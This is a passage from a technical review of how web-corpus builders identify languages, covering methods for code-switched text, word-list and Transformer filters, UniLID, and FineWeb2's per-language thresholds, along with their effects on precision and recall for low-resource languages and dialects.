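ILP4LID chooses languages for all the words in a sentence together. It uses integer linear programming, which finds the best combination of whole-number choices (here yes or no) under a set of rules. Let *c(l, t)* be the score of language *l* for word *t*, and let *y(l, t)* be 1 if the program assigns the word to that language and 0 otherwise. The simplest version maximises Σ *c(l, t)* × *y(l, t)*, with at most one language per word and two per sentence.

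That version almost always assigned words to both languages, so it got only 4% of single-language sentences right. The researchers therefore added a penalty for each language, gave the second language's scores 75% of their normal weight, and required at least five characters in each language. They also assigned a word to the main language whenever that was one of the word's ten most likely languages.

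The two studies' published scores are not comparable, because Radoła and colleagues used different test sentences and a shorter minimum length. MaskLID with GlotLID found about 10% of the Basque-Spanish mixtures in the first study and 59% in the second. But Radoła and colleagues reran MaskLID on their own test sentences, which allows a fair comparison. The table shows the percentage of exact matches.

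| Test sentences | MaskLID with GlotLID | MaskLID with LiteLID | ILP4LID with LiteLID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkish-English | 34% | 36% | 78% |
| Turkish-German | 61% | 68% | 81% |
| Basque-Spanish | 59% | 55% | 73% |
| Indonesian-English | 38% | 47% | 52% |
| Nepali-English | 3% | 16% | 38% |
| Wolof-French | 16% | 35% | 37% |
| Spanish-English | 10% | 18% | 36% |
| Hindi-English | 10% | 17% | 34% |
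| Average for mixed sentences | 29% | 37% | 54% |
| Average for single-language sentences | 80% | 97% | 88% |

ILP4LID found many more mixed sentences, but it misclassified 12% of single-language sentences, compared with 3% for MaskLID with the same identifier. A more cautious setting of ILP4LID got 96% of single-language sentences right and found 42% of the mixed ones. The figures for MaskLID with LiteLID and a five-character minimum were 94% and 39%. At similar false alarm rates, linear programming therefore adds only a few percentage points, and most of the improvement over the original MaskLID comes from better scores for single words.

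Some of the single-language test sentences were professional translations, so false alarms could be more common on the web. ILP4LID is also slow, taking about 25 seconds to process 80 sentences on a desktop computer. At that rate, a billion sentences would take about ten years, though corpus builders could divide the work among many processors.

### Removing mixed text on purpose

Some researchers look for mixed text so they can remove it. In *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied how a model's first language affects the English grammar it learns later. They trained models on English and one of 15 other languages to compare languages grammatically close to English with more distant ones. If the Indonesian text had contained more English than the Japanese text, the Indonesian model would have seen more English in training, and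 the researchers could not have separated the effect of that extra English from the effect of grammar.

They took English text from FineWeb and the other languages from FineWeb2, then filtered it in two steps. First, they discarded any sentence that fastText scored below 0.70 for the intended language. Then they labelled the words in the remaining sentences, using the identifier lingua for longer words in Latin script, and calculated a code-mixing index (CMI):

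CMI = 100 × (1 − *m*/*N*)

Here *N* is the number of words counted and *m* is the number in the sentence's most frequent language. They removed sentences with an index above 5, so a single foreign word was enough to remove any sentence of fewer than 20 words. One foreign word in 20 gives an index of exactly 5, and one in 19 gives 5.3.

The filters removed about 48 million Indonesian sentences while the researchers collected the 64 million they wanted. If those figures cover everything the researchers processed, the filters removed 43% of it. Issam and colleagues do not report how many sentences each of the two steps removed. They call the removed sentences code-switched, but some were probably ordinary Indonesian. A loanword, a foreign name or an Indonesian word that lingua mislabelled could have pushed a short sentence over the limit. Losing such sentences does little harm in an experiment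 that needs only 64 million, but the same filters could remove a lot of normal writing from a general corpus.

### Arguments for and against removal

Builders of general corpora also have reasons to remove mixed text. A second language is often a sign of noise. Shao and colleagues found that 14% of their bilingual pages combined unrelated text, such as an English passage about forest fires followed by a French notice about Flash Player. Removing mixed lines leaves fewer mislabelled lines and gives people who want only one language a cleaner corpus.

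Shao and colleagues also tested how removing bilingual pages affects models. They trained models with 1.35 billion parameters on equal amounts of English and either French, German or Spanish. Removing all bilingual pages cut the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale of 0 to 100. Restoring only the pages that had the same content in both languages raised the score to 20.2. Restoring only the code-switched pages, which were about five times as numerous as those pages, raised it to 12.4. Without any bilingual pages, scores fell by about 10% on answering questions across languages and by no more than 4% on tests of understanding and reasoning.

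On these tests, code-switched pages could be removed from a corpus with little harm if the translations stayed. However, Shao and colleagues counted articles with foreign quotations as code-switched, and none of their tests measured how well models handle sentences that mix languages.

Many bilingual people write sentences that mix languages. According to Sterner and Teufel, mixing is the main form of communication in many communities, and people use it to be more precise, faster or funnier. They found that it follows patterns that speakers recognise. They showed bilingual people pairs of sentences, one real and one in which a program had translated a word or short phrase next to the switch. The five German-English participants picked the real sentence between 76% and 85% of the time. Most of the language models tested did poorly, although larger ones did better. A corpus without mixed text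 would give models no examples of these patterns.

Mixed text may also help a model apply what it has learned in one language to another. Wang and colleagues trained two models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on 60 billion tokens of English and 600 million of Chinese. For one model, they replaced all the documents that mixed the two languages. For the other, they replaced the same number of documents but kept the mixed ones. The model trained without mixed documents was worse at predicting Chinese text, with a perplexity of 66.0 compared with 40.5 (lower is better). Its average accuracy on two Chinese tests was also lower, at 32.8% compared with 37.9%.

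Removing mixed text appears much more harmful in these results than in those of Shao and colleagues. One possible reason is that Wang and colleagues used a hundred times as much English as Chinese, whereas Shao and colleagues used equal amounts. A language with little text may depend more on the other language. If so, removing mixed text would harm low-resource languages most. However, Wang and colleagues tested only one language pair, with Chinese standing in for a low-resource language.

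Experiments with artificially mixed text disagree on whether mixing helps when the languages are distantly related. Rooryck, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Feeding BabyLMs Macaroni*, had a language model insert switches into English, Dutch and Chinese text. Small models trained first on this text and then on single-language documents did better than models that never saw it. *Introducing Code-Switched Contexts to Cognitively-Inspired Bilingual Model Training* (2026) reports that mixing generally helped English and Dutch models, but that English and Chinese models did worse with it than without it. Mazumder and Anil add that few studies check how training on mixed text affects a model's ability in each language separately.

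The evidence supports removing pages where the text in one language is unrelated to the text in the other. It gives much less support to removing every bilingual page, which would also remove the translations that helped most in Shao and colleagues' experiment.

### How much mixed text is lost

No published study seems to have measured how much code-switched text a major web corpus loses. The counts by Shao and Wang and their colleagues cover pages that had already passed a language filter. Every page in FineWeb-Edu had scored at least 0.65 for English, so the filter had probably already removed many pages split evenly between English and another language. Kargaran and colleagues cite an estimate that 3.5% of tweets are code-switched, but tweets differ too much from web pages for the gap between 3.5% and 2% to measure the loss.

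The closest thing to a direct check is in *TurEngMix* (2026), which filtered a pool of social media posts with langdetect and then with GPT-4o to build a small collection of posts that mixed Turkish and English. A manual check found mixing in 71 of 100 kept posts and 22 of 100 discarded ones. The share of mixed posts lost depends on how many posts were discarded. If ten were discarded for every one kept, the filtering lost about three-quarters of the mixed posts.

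## Experiments with better identifiers, word lists and thresholds

Corpus builders can clean a noisy corpus by filtering the text again or using a better identifier. Caswell and colleagues tried both on the Google crawl, where the median share of sentences in the right language was about 5%. They wrote two filters that used word lists and trained a new identifier based on the Transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. All three made most of the corpora cleaner but also removed genuine text, in some languages far more than expected from tests on clean sentences.

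### Two filters based on word lists

The first filter keeps a sentence if enough of its words, at least 20% in the main test, are on a list of known words in the language. People had checked the lists, which had a median length of about 15,000 words. This filter works well on sentences misidentified because of a chance resemblance in spelling, such as the Oromo corpus's English sentences about essays, because few of their words are on the Oromo list.

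A word-list filter is much less useful for screening out text in a more common related language. Nearly every word in an English sentence could also be on a list of Nigerian Pidgin words, so the sentence would pass. Heavy borrowing causes the same problem between unrelated languages, such as Chuvash and Russian. If a language is written without spaces, the list contains single characters, so the filter lets through almost any text in the same script.

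The second filter keeps a sentence if it contains at least one word from a short list of distinctive words. *Wetin* ("what") is common in Nigerian Pidgin and does not occur in English, so "Wetin dey happen?" passes and an English news report fails. A Pidgin sentence with none of the listed words, such as "Born August 28, 1991", also fails. To limit these losses, Caswell and colleagues made each list long enough that at least 90% of held-out sentences in the language contained a listed word.

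### Scoring distinctive words

The standard measure of how distinctive a word is, tf-idf, multiplies the word's frequency in one language by a factor that gets smaller as more of the other languages use it. That factor treats all languages alike, so sharing a word with English counts no more than sharing it with K'iche', a Mayan language of Guatemala. On the web, though, English causes far more false positives. Caswell and colleagues therefore also divided by the word's frequency on the web, which they estimated from 7 million random sentences:

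score(*w*, *l*) = *f*(*w*, *l*) × log(*L* / *n*(*w*)) / *f*(*w*, web)

Here *f*(*w*, *l*) is the frequency of word *w* in the training text for language *l*, *L* is the number of languages, and *n*(*w*) is the number of other languages whose training text contains the word. The preprint has 1 in place of *L*, which would make the middle factor zero or negative for any word shared with another language. The version above assumes that this is a mistake and uses the usual formula.

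As an example with invented frequencies, suppose there are 200 languages. *Wetin* makes up 0.2% of the words in the Pidgin training text and 0.00001% of words on the web, and it appears in two other languages. With natural logarithms, its score is 0.002 × 4.6 / 0.0000001, or about 92,000, so it goes on the list. *Market* makes up 0.1% of the Pidgin words and 0.02% of words on the web, and it appears in 50 other languages. Its score is 0.001 × 1.39 / 0.0002, or about 7, which is too low for the list.

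### Word lists compared with a Transformer

The Transformer learned from labelled sentences, as other identifiers do, and also from unlabelled text in the crawl, which gave it examples of how people write on the web. This combination is called semi-supervised learning. On clean test sentences, the version for 624 languages had a 44% lower average false positive rate than the older type of identifier.

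People then judged samples from the crawl after each method had filtered it. The table shows the percentage of sentences in the right language for 12 of the 17 languages tested.

| Language | Unfiltered | Share of known words | One distinctive word | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twi | 49 | 83 | 83 | 82 |
| Ahirani | 49 | 38 | 46 | 96 |
| Kinyarwanda | 37 | 80 | 88 | 91 |
| Surjapuri | 31 | 46 | 61 | 60 |
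| Chechen | 24 | 84 | 49 | 98 |
| Cherokee | 16 | 95 | 97 | 47 |
| Oromo | 5 | 78 | 80 | 33 |
| Chuvash | 5 | 3 | 22 | 5 |
| Bhojpuri | 4 | 3 | 4 | 83 |
| Swiss German | 2 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Zhuang | 1 | 59 | 3 | 15 |
| Guinea-Bissau Creole | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The most precise method varied by language. The distinctive-word filter had the highest precision for seven of the 17 languages, the Transformer for six and the word-share filter for one. Methods tied for two languages, and none worked for Guinea-Bissau Creole.

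The Transformer had its clearest advantage with languages that are easy to confuse with a more common relative, such as Bhojpuri with Hindi, but most of the sentences it accepted as Swiss German were not Swiss German. It did badly on Cherokee because it kept English sentences written in Cherokee letters. Both word lists removed most of these because the words are not Cherokee. Caswell and colleagues also ranked the languages by how easily they could be mistaken for a larger one. As this risk rose, the precision of the word-share filter fell sharply (a correlation of −0.75), while the Transformer's hardly changed (0.15), though 17 languages are too few for firm conclusions.

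For Guinea-Bissau Creole, the three methods removed 19%, 36% and 76% of the text, but raters found no genuine sentences in any of the samples. The text labelled as this creole may have contained almost none of it, in which case no filter could have produced a usable corpus. Caswell and colleagues suggest choosing the distinctive words for such languages by hand, an approach that had looked promising in early experiments with Nigerian Pidgin.

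Caswell and colleagues report a median precision of 5.5% before filtering, 52.5% with the word-share filter, 47.5% with distinctive words and 71.2% with the Transformer. But the medians for the 17 languages in their appendix table are 6%, 59%, 49% and 60.3%, which put the Transformer barely ahead of the word-share filter. All four reported medians would be correct if the table omitted an eighteenth language for which the Transformer did well and the word lists did worse.

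### How much genuine text the filters kept

Caswell and colleagues measured recall only on clean sentences, and the Transformer kept a median of 98.7% of those. Their appendix also gives the share of each crawled corpus that every method removed, which makes it possible to estimate recall on web text:

share of genuine text kept = precision after filtering × share of all text kept / precision before filtering

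The Transformer kept 13.4% of the text labelled Ahirani, a language of western India, and 96.4% of what it kept was genuine. The genuine Ahirani it kept therefore made up 12.9% of the labelled text. Before filtering, 49.1% of the labelled text was genuine, so the Transformer kept only about 26% of the genuine Ahirani (12.9 / 49.1). The table shows the same calculation for four languages that had enough genuine text before filtering for a usable estimate.

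| Language | Share of known words | One distinctive word | Transformer | Transformer on clean sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahirani | 57% | 47% | 26% | 98.6% |
| Surjapuri | 96% | 94% | 43% | 95.6% |
| Chechen | 91% | 63% | 87% | 99.9% |
| Kinyarwanda | 89% | 90% | 96% | 98.8% |

These estimates could easily be wrong by ten points or more, because some of the samples had only 100 sentences. The Transformer's losses in Ahirani and Surjapuri are too large for sampling error to explain. Both languages share a lot of vocabulary with Hindi. Raters may have accepted sentences that are valid in more than one language, and the Transformer may have assigned those to the larger language. For Oromo, the formula suggests that each method kept only about 16% of the genuine text, but that figure depends on about five genuine sentences in the first sample.

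Caswell and colleagues later combined the methods in a larger crawl for 600 languages. They ran a word-share filter first, with longer lists to protect recall, so the slower Transformer had less text to process. For the 500 languages outside the 100 largest, the word lists left 3.2 billion sentences and the Transformer reduced these to 600 million. The median corpus shrank from 970,000 sentences to 100,000. Nobody has counted how many of the 2.6 billion sentences that the Transformer removed were in the right language.

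Even after those losses, the corpora were large for their time. For 59 smaller languages that also appear in CCNet and OSCAR, the median corpus had 1.4 million sentences, compared with 78,000 in CCNet and 8,000 in OSCAR. Google had searched far more of the web, so better identification accounts for only part of the difference.

### Cleaning CCAligned

Kreutzer and colleagues tested a similar Transformer on CCAligned, a parallel corpus that did very poorly in their audit. For languages in which fewer than half of the sampled pairs were correct, they kept a pair only if the identifier agreed with the language label on both sides. Median precision rose from 13.8% to 43.9%, but recall fell by 77.5%. The filter cannot detect wrong translations between correctly identified languages, which helps explain why precision stayed below 50%.

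The corpus for Lingala, a language of central Africa, improved most, from 8% correct to 80%. The Oromo corpus rose from 2% to 33%. Each lost about half of its correct sentences and shrank from about 22,000 pairs, to about 3,000 for Lingala and 1,000 for Oromo. Kreutzer and colleagues thought that these would probably be too small to train a useful translation system. The filtered Lingala corpus is still easier to work with than the original because most of it is correct, but the filtered Oromo corpus is very small and still mostly wrong.

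### More labels and cleaner training text

A filter can only remove text already labelled as the target language. To find text in that language that was given another label, corpus builders need an identifier that covers more languages or identifies them more accurately. GlotLID and OpenLID are both fastText models, so their improvements come mainly from their training text and labels.

GlotLID's developers concentrated on coverage, which reached 2,102 labels in version 3.0. A new label can improve two corpora at once. A Kinyarwanda label, for example, lets the identifier put Kinyarwanda pages in a Kinyarwanda corpus and keep them out of the Shona corpus. But each new label also adds another way to misclassify a text, as happened with the Somali texts that GlotLID assigned to Oromo and Wolof.

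OpenLID covers about 200 languages, and its developers have focused more on quality. For the first version, they checked samples from each source of training text by hand. The latest version, OpenLID-v3, adds training text, merges some labels and includes a label for text that is not language.

Penedo and colleagues compared two identifiers, lid.176 and GlotLID, by training language models on the pages each one labelled as a given language, regardless of confidence score. They did this for nine languages. GlotLID's pages produced better models for the languages with more text and slightly worse models for the languages with less. They still chose GlotLID because it covers many more languages. Even a mediocre label is better than none for a language that lid.176 lacks, but they could not measure that gain in this experiment.

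### Identifying languages with a tokenizer

*What Language is This?* introduces an identifier called UniLID, which needs much less training text. It adapts a tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces (tokens) before a language model reads it. UniLID works in four steps:

1. It learns a vocabulary of 100,000 pieces, which all the languages share.
2. For each language separately, it estimates how likely each piece is.
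3. Given a new text, it finds the most likely way to cut it up in each language and multiplies the probabilities of the pieces.
4. It chooses the language with the highest result.

UniLID can split the same word differently in different languages. In Pidgin, *wetin* could be a single piece with a probability of 0.003. That piece would hardly ever appear in English text, so the best English split might be *wet* and *in*, with probabilities of 0.00002 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0000002, which makes the word 15,000 times more likely in Pidgin than in English. (These figures are also invented.) "Born August 28, 1991" would get almost the same result in both languages, so UniLID cannot tell which language a sentence is in when it would be identical in both.

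Because each language has its own table of probabilities, developers can add a language without retraining the rest, whereas fastText would need retraining on all of them. Separate tables could suit a variety such as Louisiana Creole, which no major identifier covers. To test how much text a language needs, the researchers trained both programs on small samples of Wikipedia paragraphs in 235 languages. The table shows the percentage of test paragraphs that each program labelled correctly.

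| Paragraphs per language | UniLID | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69.5 | 10.5 |
| 25 | 89.0 | 13.3 |
| 50 | 92.6 | 67.8 |
| 100 | 94.2 | 85.7 |
| 500 | 95.6 | 94.6 |

In this test, every language had equally little training text. Real training collections are very uneven, and UniLID did worse on them. The researchers also trained it on 1,940 combinations of language and script, 56 of which had fewer than 500 samples. Its average F1 on those 56 was 0.596, compared with 0.750 for fastText. The tables for small languages contained poor estimates for pieces missing from their training text, so UniLID mislabeled text from many other languages as these small ones.

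The researchers added two corrections. The first caps the probability of unseen pieces. When a language with little training text wins narrowly, the second can reassign the text being classified to a runner-up with at least 100,000 training samples. Together they raised the average F1 for the 56 smallest languages to 0.781, slightly above fastText's.

The second correction can also remove genuine text in a small language. When the researchers tested only text written in those 56 languages, average F1 fell from 0.857 to 0.820, and fastText scored 0.915. The first comparison also counts text in larger languages that was mislabelled as one of the 56, and the corrections removed a lot of it. The second comparison gives more weight to mistakes on the small languages' own text. Someone searching for rare text might therefore prefer to leave out the second correction and accept a noisier result.

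### Results on dialects and web text

UniLID's researchers also tested it on 14 national varieties of five languages or language groups. The table shows average F1.

| Varieties | UniLID | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English (US, UK) | 0.835 | 0.688 |
| Spanish (Spain, Argentina) | 0.850 | 0.760 |
| Portuguese (Brazil, Portugal) | 0.770 | 0.669 |
| French (Belgium, France, Canada, Switzerland) | 0.534 | 0.597 |
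| Serbian, Croatian, Bosnian, Montenegrin | 0.769 | 0.208 |
| All 14 | 0.723 | 0.532 |

Much of the overall difference comes from Croatian, Bosnian and Montenegrin, for which fastText scored zero. These languages had only 16, 16 and 4 test samples, respectively. Without the Serbian-Croatian group, the averages are 0.70 for UniLID and 0.66 for fastText.

The method's ability to separate British from American English is evidence that it can detect small differences, but an English filter is unlikely to remove either variety. The test did not include African American English (AAE), Nigerian Pidgin or any other creole. To keep AAE in an English corpus, an identifier only has to recognise it as English, which is a different task from telling dialects apart.

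UniLID correctly labelled 84.8% of CommonLID's web lines, or 86.2% with the corrections. A narrower label counted as correct if it belonged to the broader language the annotator had chosen. The researchers did not score other identifiers by this rule, so these results cannot be compared directly with those of GlotLID or CLD2.

UniLID has clear weaknesses outside Latin script. With the full set of 1,940 labels, its average F1 was 0.675 for languages in Greek script and 0.811 for those in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, compared with 0.925 and 0.932 for fastText. The researchers attribute this to UniLID's shared vocabulary, which was built mostly from text in Latin script. UniLID also took longer to label a text, about 0.31 milliseconds compared with 0.17 for fastText, but it trained in about five hours instead of 45.

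### A separate threshold for each language

Changing a threshold costs almost nothing to run, but someone has to decide where to put it. Penedo and colleagues set FineWeb2's thresholds with a formula, based on the scores of all the pages that GlotLID had given a language's label:

threshold = max(0.3, min(0.9, median − standard deviation))

The standard deviation measures how widely the scores are spread. The formula never sets a threshold below 0.3 or above 0.9.

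Suppose GlotLID labels seven pages as a language, with scores of 0.20, 0.55, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.99. The median is 0.90 and the standard deviation is about 0.27, so the threshold is 0.63. The pipeline discards the first two pages and keeps the other five. If another language had a median of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.25, the formula would raise its threshold from 0.25 to 0.3. A language that GlotLID recognises easily might have a median of 0.99 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the formula would lower its threshold from 0.94 to 0.9.

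This is much more lenient than a fixed threshold of 0.65 or 0.7 for a language whose genuine pages often get middling scores. However, the formula uses the scores of all pages with the label, including mislabelled ones. If 90 of every 100 pages labelled Nigerian Pidgin were really English, the median would mostly reflect GlotLID's scores for those English pages, and the genuine Pidgin pages would have little influence on the threshold.

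### The training experiments behind the thresholds

Penedo and colleagues based the formula on experiments in nine languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Turkish. For each language, they raised the threshold in steps that each removed another 5% of the pages, and trained a separate model of 1.46 billion parameters at each step. They then compared the models on tests of reading comprehension, general knowledge, language understanding and common sense.

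The best threshold varied a lot between languages. Arabic and Russian models did best with thresholds above 0.8, while the best Swahili model used about 0.3, which still removed almost 65% of the pages. Applying the Arabic threshold to Swahili would have discarded even more text and produced a worse model. For most of the nine languages, the formula chose a threshold in the range that had produced the best models.

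None of the nine languages is a creole or a nonstandard dialect. Penedo and colleagues class Swahili and Telugu as low-resource, but each has tens of millions of speakers. They also used the formula to set thresholds for Haitian Creole, Nigerian Pidgin and more than a thousand other languages without such experiments, because there was too little text to train on or no suitable test. The experiments did not include English, so FineWeb's English threshold stayed at 0.65.

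The experiments measured how useful the remaining text was for standard tests, which is different from recall. A low-scoring page labelled Swahili might be spam, a page in another language, or an informal blog with a lot of English. Removing all three could raise a model's reading comprehension score even if the model got worse at understanding informal Swahili.

Penedo and colleagues also tested the complete FineWeb2 pipeline on a wider set of languages, adding German, Indonesian, Italian, Japanese and Vietnamese, which they had not used to design it. Models trained on FineWeb2 beat those trained on earlier multilingual corpora in 11 of the 14 languages. Deduplication and quality filters also affected that result, so it does not show how much the language identification thresholds contributed.

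### What each fix improves

The table compares the automatic fixes, including two from earlier sections. Coverage means the number of varieties that an identifier can label.

| Fix | Main gain | Main cost | Tests on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of known words | Precision | A checked word list for each language | 17 languages, judged by people |
| One distinctive word | Precision | Loss of sentences without a listed word | 17 languages, judged by people |
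| Semi-supervised Transformer | Precision | Slow; large losses in some languages | 17 languages and CCAligned |
| GlotLID | Coverage | Labelled text in about 2,000 languages | CommonLID and samples from GlotCC |
| OpenLID-v3 | Precision | Merged labels for some close varieties | Samples in a few languages |
| UniLID | Coverage from little training text | About twice fastText's running time | CommonLID |
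| FineWeb2's thresholds | A balance of precision and recall for each language | Many training runs to choose the formula | Models in nine languages |
| Second check with a dialect model, for AAE | Recall | Location and census data | None (tweets) |
| MaskLID, for code-switching | Recall | False second languages | None (mostly social media) |

The two fixes designed to recover missed dialect and mixed text have not been tested on web pages. The web tests of the word lists and the Transformer measured only precision, so a method that dropped most of a language could still score highest, as the Transformer did for Ahirani.

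Computing time also limits which fixes a builder can combine. Word lists are fast enough to run on a whole crawl. A Transformer is too slow for that, but it can recheck a smaller set of pages selected by a faster program. If the aim is to recover text, the second check should cover the pages near the threshold. Caswell and colleagues used their Transformer only on text that had passed the word lists, so it could not recover any rejected text.

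### Help from speakers

Speakers of a language can supply text that no identifier has selected. Google asked native speakers to write sentences for Caswell and colleagues' training data. UniLID's results suggest that 50 paragraphs could be enough to start with, which a few volunteers could realistically supply. The paragraphs should include informal writing and different spellings, or the identifier will learn only one kind of text. This may have happened with the Chechen sentences that used the digit 1 for a letter.

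Speakers can also check what a pipeline has produced. Penedo and colleagues thank people who inspected FineWeb2 in their own languages, and mention FineWeb-C, a community project that annotates its pages. Corpora that experts designed for a single language sometimes produced better models than FineWeb2 did, so local knowledge is still useful alongside a general pipeline, even for languages with plenty of text.

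Corpus builders can also use a list of known websites to find text that an identifier would miss. Google's Corpus Crawler collects pages from sites known to publish in a particular language. If a newspaper from Réunion has a creole section, a builder can collect it directly, even if GlotLID would label half the articles French. FineWeb2's rule for rescuing pages with "pidgin" or "naija" in their addresses is a simpler version of this. Such lists favour established publishers and will miss most creole comments on a French site. Searching for distinctive words, as Dent and colleagues did, can find new sites to add.

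Corpus builders can make missing text easier to find by publishing what they discard. Penedo and colleagues released FineWeb2's text from before the quality filters, which let Dent and colleagues find many more creole documents. Similar files for the English filter would let speakers of AAE or Nigerian Pidgin sample the pages that scored just below the 0.65 threshold. Including the full text would make these files enormous, but they would need only addresses, labels and scores because Common Crawl already stores the pages.

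Finally, builders can publish a short note on the quality of each language's corpus. For Shona in mC4, they could include a warning that more than half of a sample was in other languages. They could also list the identifier, the threshold and any dialects or spellings that speakers expected but did not find. At two hours per note, the slowest pace in the audit by Kreutzer and colleagues, 1,000 notes would take about 2,000 hours. That is roughly a year's work for one person, but the notes would require readers of 1,000 languages.
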